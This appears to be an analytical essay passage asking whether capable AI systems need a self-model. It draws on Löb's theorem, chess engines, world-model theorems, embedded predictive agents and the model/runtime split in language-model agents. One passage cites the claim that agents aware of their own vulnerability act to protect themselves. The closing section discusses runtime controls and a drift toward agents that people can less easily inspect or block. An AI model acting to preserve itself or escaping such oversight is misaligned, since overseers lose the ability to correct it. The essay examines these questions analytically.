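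This information also doesn't let Milawa prove more theorems in principle, because B accepts only formulas that A could prove with enough time and memory. It does make proofs shorter and give Milawa a safe way to change its own checker. If a programmer had installed B without a proof, the prover would have been just as fast but less trustworthy.

A program that had to judge its own replacements without a rule fixed in advance by a programmer would face a harder problem, because it would need to conclude that whatever its successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if this statement is provable here, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove, so it can't prove in general that a successor with the same logic is right. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar (2015) obtained a principle of this kind for HOL by assuming a type of object about as large as an inaccessible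 cardinal. They had to distinguish an "inner" HOL, which the proof describes, from an "outer" HOL, which does the proving, even though the two have the same rules. To cover a program that may replace itself repeatedly, they needed an infinite series of such assumptions, each stronger than the one before.

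## What narrow performance shows about general reasoning

Suppose someone claims that every system with capability C has a self-model of kind M. A counterexample must have C and lack M, so a defender of the claim can reject a proposed counterexample by denying that it has C or by showing that it has M. A chess engine refutes some versions of the claim but not others.

| Claim | Does a chess engine refute it? |
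|---|---|
| Every superhuman problem solver represents itself as an object in the world | Yes, because Stockfish is superhuman and contains nothing of the kind |
| Every superhuman problem solver keeps statistics on its own run | No, because the leading engines keep them |
| Every system that can handle many kinds of task has a self-model | No, because a chess engine can't handle many kinds of task |
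| Some capable systems need a self-model | No, because the claim allows for systems that don't |
| A self-model usually makes a capable system easier to build | No, because only a comparison of many systems could test this |

The necessity claim also requires the self-model to be accurate, so a capable system with false information about itself would count against the claim. Cicero is nearly such a system, since it generated a message claiming to have a girlfriend and still scored twice the human average. But its information about its own planned orders was mostly right, so the example refutes only the claim that a strong player must have accurate information about what it is.

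### The case for real counterexamples

Chess is good evidence against the strong form of the claim because Hofstadter made his prediction before anyone knew the result, and he could have been right.

Engineers wrote Deep Blue's evaluation of positions, so one could argue that its intelligence was theirs. This argument is weaker for AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by one method from the rules alone. ReBeL extended much the same approach to poker.

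SAT solvers are even more general. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that if a computer can quickly check proposed solutions to a problem, the problem can be translated into a logical formula. The same solver can therefore colour numbers, place points in a plane and complete Sudokus. This is a wide range of reasoning, and none of it requires the solver to represent what it is.

However, people choose each problem and put it into a form the program can use. They also have to train a separate AlphaZero network for each game and decide how long to train it, so it is hard to credit the program with all of that generality.

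### The case that the solver was left out

The other explanation is that these systems succeed because the right answer doesn't depend on any fact about them. The best evidence is from cases where such a fact did matter. Leela evaluated a drawn position well enough but lost on time. KataGo played superhuman Go but lost to a weak program that had trained against it. DeepStack, which did well against professionals, would lose chips if its range were wrong.

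People also do a lot of work, such as replacing failing hardware, so that the solver doesn't have to consider itself as part of the problem. A general reasoner would have nobody to do this for every task. A consultant, for example, has to estimate how much she can finish by Friday and whether her clients will believe her when she promises it.

But some programs do well without a self-model even where their own tendencies affect the result. The Generals.io agent and Ataraxos's Stratego network don't calculate how their moves look to an opponent who knows their policy, because training has already adjusted those moves. Any fact about the solver that affects the answer still has to be accounted for, but this can happen during training or when a programmer writes the code.

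### Whether this explanation could be wrong

The claim that general reasoning requires a self-model cannot be refuted if its defenders call a task narrow because a system without a self-model performed it. To make the claim testable, they have to say which domains are closed before anyone builds a system for them.

The definition of a closed domain allows for a superhuman solver that has no representation of itself, because the definition refers only to the problem, not to how well a program does or what is inside it. Predicting whether a molecule will bind to a protein is closed, while managing a very large investment fund is open because the fund's own orders change the prices it pays.

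The claim can also become trivial. In the game where counters disappear while the solver thinks, suppose someone changes the computer's speed at random before each game and the solver has to commit to a move in advance. If it still chooses correctly nearly every time, its choices must vary with its speed, so it must have information about its speed. No experiment could contradict this, and it proves very little, since a single measurement of the computer's speed would provide that information.

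The middle form of the claim is more interesting because it could be false. It implies that good performance across many open tasks requires more self-knowledge than a few such measurements. It would count against the claim if a single system ran long projects, managed its own computing budget and negotiated with people who knew it was a program, all about as well as a skilled person. The projects would have to differ so much that a programmer could not have supplied the necessary facts about the system in advance. Researchers would also have to find that the system used a clock and a budget counter, and that scrambling everything else it had learned about itself did not affect its results.

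No current system provides this evidence. Chess engines can't do the projects, and the language models that might do them learned about themselves from their training text.

### What a general agent must know about its environment

Researchers have proved that a sufficiently general agent must have a model of its environment, a result related to the middle form. An older result, the good regulator theorem of 1970, supposedly showed that anything able to control a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that, under strong assumptions, the theorem proves only that the controller's behaviour is deterministic. A device that did the same thing in every situation would meet that condition.

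Their own theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, written P(s′ | s, a), never changes. The agent can see the whole state and can get from any state to any other.

A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into sequences, and the agent can be given a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

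The agent is a policy that receives a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. It counts as general if, for every goal up to depth n,

probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × the highest possible probability of success

where δ is its permitted failure rate. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this robot must succeed at least 72% of the time. The definition says nothing about how the agent works or how it learned.

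Richens and colleagues prove that one can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to offer the agent a series of bets and see which side it takes. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it. The robot must push the door ten times, and its first action commits it to aiming for either at most r openings or more than r.

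The second result is better when r is 6, with a 65% chance, and the first is better when r is 7, with a 62% chance. An ideal robot switches from the second to the first as r goes from 6 to 7, which shows that the door opens about seven times in ten. A less capable robot may switch too early or too late, so the estimate is less precise.

With δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, the error is at most about 0.07 for the door and about 0.015 for an event with a probability of 0.01. The second limit is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about rare events. At a depth of 10,001, both limits are ten times smaller.

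The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. An agent choosing the lever more likely to switch on a light at the next step should make the same choice whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.4 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent optimal only for immediate goals puts no limits on any transition probability, so such an agent doesn't need a model that predicts its environment.

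They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose partly at random. The proof for random choices requires δ to be below one half. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that aren't told which task they face. They see only their own history, so any information about the environment has to be in their memory.

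A chess engine doesn't meet the theorem's conditions because it pursues one goal and users can't give it another, such as getting both knights to the edge of the board. The theorem thus gives a reason to expect general agents to contain information that narrow ones may lack. But it shows only that the information is present in the policy, and Richens and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the agent uses it to plan.

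### When the environment contains the agent

If a general agent must model its environment, and the real environment contains the agent, then it seems that the agent must model itself. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) argues that a sufficiently general model of a system's surroundings must also represent the system, including its memory, uncertainty and future actions.

The theorem does support a small part of this conclusion. Suppose the state includes a robot's battery level. If the robot can recharge and the other assumptions hold, a robot that reliably achieves distant goals must contain information about how quickly its battery runs down. But another program that took over the robot could use this information unchanged, because the information is about the robot's body, not the program controlling it.

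For the theorem to cover the program that chooses the actions, the state would have to include that program, and several of the theorem's assumptions would then fail. The theorem needs a probability for the result of every action in every state. But a state that includes the program already determines what the program will do, or at least how likely each action is, so it's unclear what would follow from an action the program never takes in that state. The agent with the $5 and $10 notes has the same difficulty.

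The agent would also have to see its entire state. *Embedded Agency* explains that this can't work in full detail, because an agent's complete model of itself would be as large as the whole agent. Cifuentes's extension to partly visible environments relaxes this requirement, but he still assumes that every state remains reachable.

That assumption fails if the agent can be destroyed. Unlike pushing a door, falling off a roof isn't something the robot can repeat a hundred times to find out how often the fall breaks it. This information matters because, as Hibbard observes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, agents that take their own vulnerability into account will act to protect themselves. Learning causes a similar problem if it changes the agent. The transition probabilities then stay fixed only if the state includes everything the agent has learned, but in that case the agent can't return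 to an earlier state without forgetting.

Even without these problems, the theorem might not require a complete self-model. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that no agent can be competent at every goal in a world much larger than itself, and that an agent's model has to be accurate only about the parts of the world its goals depend on. For example, an agent that opens doors may need to know its reach but not its source code.

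In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) treats the agent's body as fixed but notes that one could add a variable for different bodies. That variable would help a program that has to control several robots, but the model would still not represent the program itself.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that is part of its world. The agent considers many possible "universes", each of which specifies how both the agent and its surroundings behave. It uses them to predict its next action and the observation that will follow. After each turn, it gives more weight to the universes that predicted both well.

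This agent has a self-model by definition, so the theory doesn't prove that a capable agent must have one. The version with unlimited planning ignores its self-model when it chooses, and looks for the policy that works best given its predictions about its surroundings. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with no self-model could behave identically if it were given those same predictions as its only hypothesis.

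They also prove that the agent behaves like an ordinary one if it starts out treating its own policy and its surroundings as unrelated. Its behavior can differ when its own choice is evidence about something else. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

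Let p be the probability that the other player makes the same choice. If the agent treats its choice as evidence about the other player's, cooperating earns 2p points on average and defecting earns p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 2p. Cooperating is therefore better if p is above 3/4, and p is 1 if the other player is an exact copy. An ordinary agent instead treats the other player's choice as already settled. Defecting then earns one point more than cooperating whatever that choice is, so two such agents both defect and get 1 point each.

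Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should cooperate with a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating doesn't cause the copy to cooperate. But two copies that cooperate score more than two that defect, so an agent can benefit from knowing how similar it is to the other player. This could matter in practice if many agents run on the same language model, though a designer could sometimes get the same result by giving them a fixed rule to cooperate with copies.

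A self-model can also make up for limited planning. An agent that looks one step ahead needs an estimate of how it will act afterwards, which its self-model provides. As the self-model learns to predict the agent's improved choices, each further step of planning builds on them. Under additional assumptions, the agent eventually plans as well as one with unlimited look-ahead. AlphaZero's learned values make up for limited look-ahead in a similar way.

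The self-model can also do harm if the agent believes that departing from its usual behaviour is a sign that it lives in a bad universe. The agent then never departs from that behaviour, so it never discovers its mistake. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the right set of beliefs can trap an agent in any deterministic policy, however poor.

The theory's ideal agents are impossible to compute, and they can predict one another consistently only if they all consult the same "oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can. The theory identifies situations in which self-prediction would be useful, but it doesn't show that general capability depends on it.

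### Not designed in, but perhaps present

Language models can talk about themselves, although nobody designed them to. Aaronson argues that this refutes a central idea many readers took from *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that self-reference is the secret of intelligence. He notes that developers did not have to build self-reference into the network, the hardware or the training, setting aside the instructions that tell a model its role and the fact that a model reads its own earlier output. He thinks models learned to discuss themselves the same way they learned to discuss Pokémon and plate tectonics.

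This is a strong argument against the view that engineers must build self-reference into an intelligent machine, but it doesn't show that such a machine can do without self-reference. Richens and colleagues' theorem, for example, shows that the agents it covers must have learned a world model even if their designers gave them none. The fact that nobody built something into a system is therefore weak evidence that the system doesn't need it.

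Aaronson compares language models to computers, which can run programs that take their own code as input even though nobody had to add this ability. But the comparison also supports the other side. A theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 implies that every universal programming language has programs that can obtain and use their own source code. A language without this ability would not be universal.

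An ordinary sorting program never refers to itself, even though its programming language would allow it to. Similarly, a language model may be able to describe itself but not use that ability when it proves a theorem.

Aaronson anticipates the reply that self-reference emerged in language models by itself, and that Hofstadter's book never ruled this out. He doubts that anyone who hadn't grown up with the book would find this a useful way to think about the models. His doubt doesn't show that the reply is false, but anyone defending it has to explain what the self-reference consists of and what would fail without it.

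Alexis Hunt, commenting on the post, suggests two possible loops in which models review their work before submitting it and other models help to train them. But reviewing a draft doesn't require a representation of its author, and Hunt agrees that such loops aren't necessary in principle. Another commenter objects that Hofstadter was trying to explain consciousness, not intelligence. If so, no test of performance could refute his explanation, but his prediction about chess was about performance.

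### Keeping the solver inside a larger system

Engineers can often avoid giving a solver a self-model by having other software manage how it interacts with the world. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes this arrangement in agents built on language models. A trained model produces text, and a conventional program around it, the *runtime*, turns the text into actions. The runtime determines which tools the model can use, what it remembers, how often it can retry and when it must stop. The model has this information only if the runtime includes it in the model's input. The "Cartesian cut" of the title is the boundary between model and runtime, named after Descartes' division of mind and body.

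Chess programs have a similar division when a network evaluates the position and separate code manages the clock. The network can then treat every position as a closed problem. The system still contains facts about the solver, in the form of runtime counters and limits its developers chose. For example, a rule to give up after three failed attempts reflects a rough judgement of how often a fourth would succeed.

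This division lets developers record what an agent does, restrict its tools and change its limits without retraining the model. But small changes to the wording of a prompt or the format of the memory can greatly alter the agent's behaviour, even if the task is the same. A poor runtime can also hide what a model can do, so a minor repair may suddenly make the agent much more capable. The paper treats this as a safety risk because the effects of such changes are hard to predict.

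Another drawback is that the model and the runtime can exchange only what fits into their text format. If the model is close to a solution on its third attempt but has no way to report this, the runtime will stop it anyway. The model may also misjudge what it can achieve with a particular tool, because it learned more from records of what people did than from the results of its own actions. Its errors can then build up on long tasks.

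The paper describes two options for developers. One is to keep the boundary strong and leave all actions to people, as in Scientist AI. This limits what the system can do by itself, but people may follow bad advice or gradually stop checking it. The other is to train one system to manage its own memory, decide when to stop, and recover from errors. This system might adapt better when conditions change, but people would have fewer chances to inspect or block it.

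The paper predicts a drift towards the second alternative unless someone works against it. When developers train agents on the results of long tasks, the model can learn when to retry or stop, so the runtime no longer needs a rule for it. Some information about the solver would then move into the solver. Better performance would suggest that the information is useful there, but the improvement could also come from removing the restrictive text format.

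The paper reports no experiments and leaves open whether agents reach a limit if these functions stay outside the model. Researchers could use tasks of increasing length to compare two agents built on the same model, one with fixed rules for retrying and stopping and one that has learned its own. If the second agent's lead grew with task length, however much developers improved the first agent's runtime, that would be evidence for the middle form of the necessity claim. The evidence would be stronger if the lead disappeared when researchers scrambled what the second agent had learned about itself. If better runtimes kept closing the gap, a solver could take on ever longer tasks without a self-model, as long as developers kept supplying the facts about the solver.
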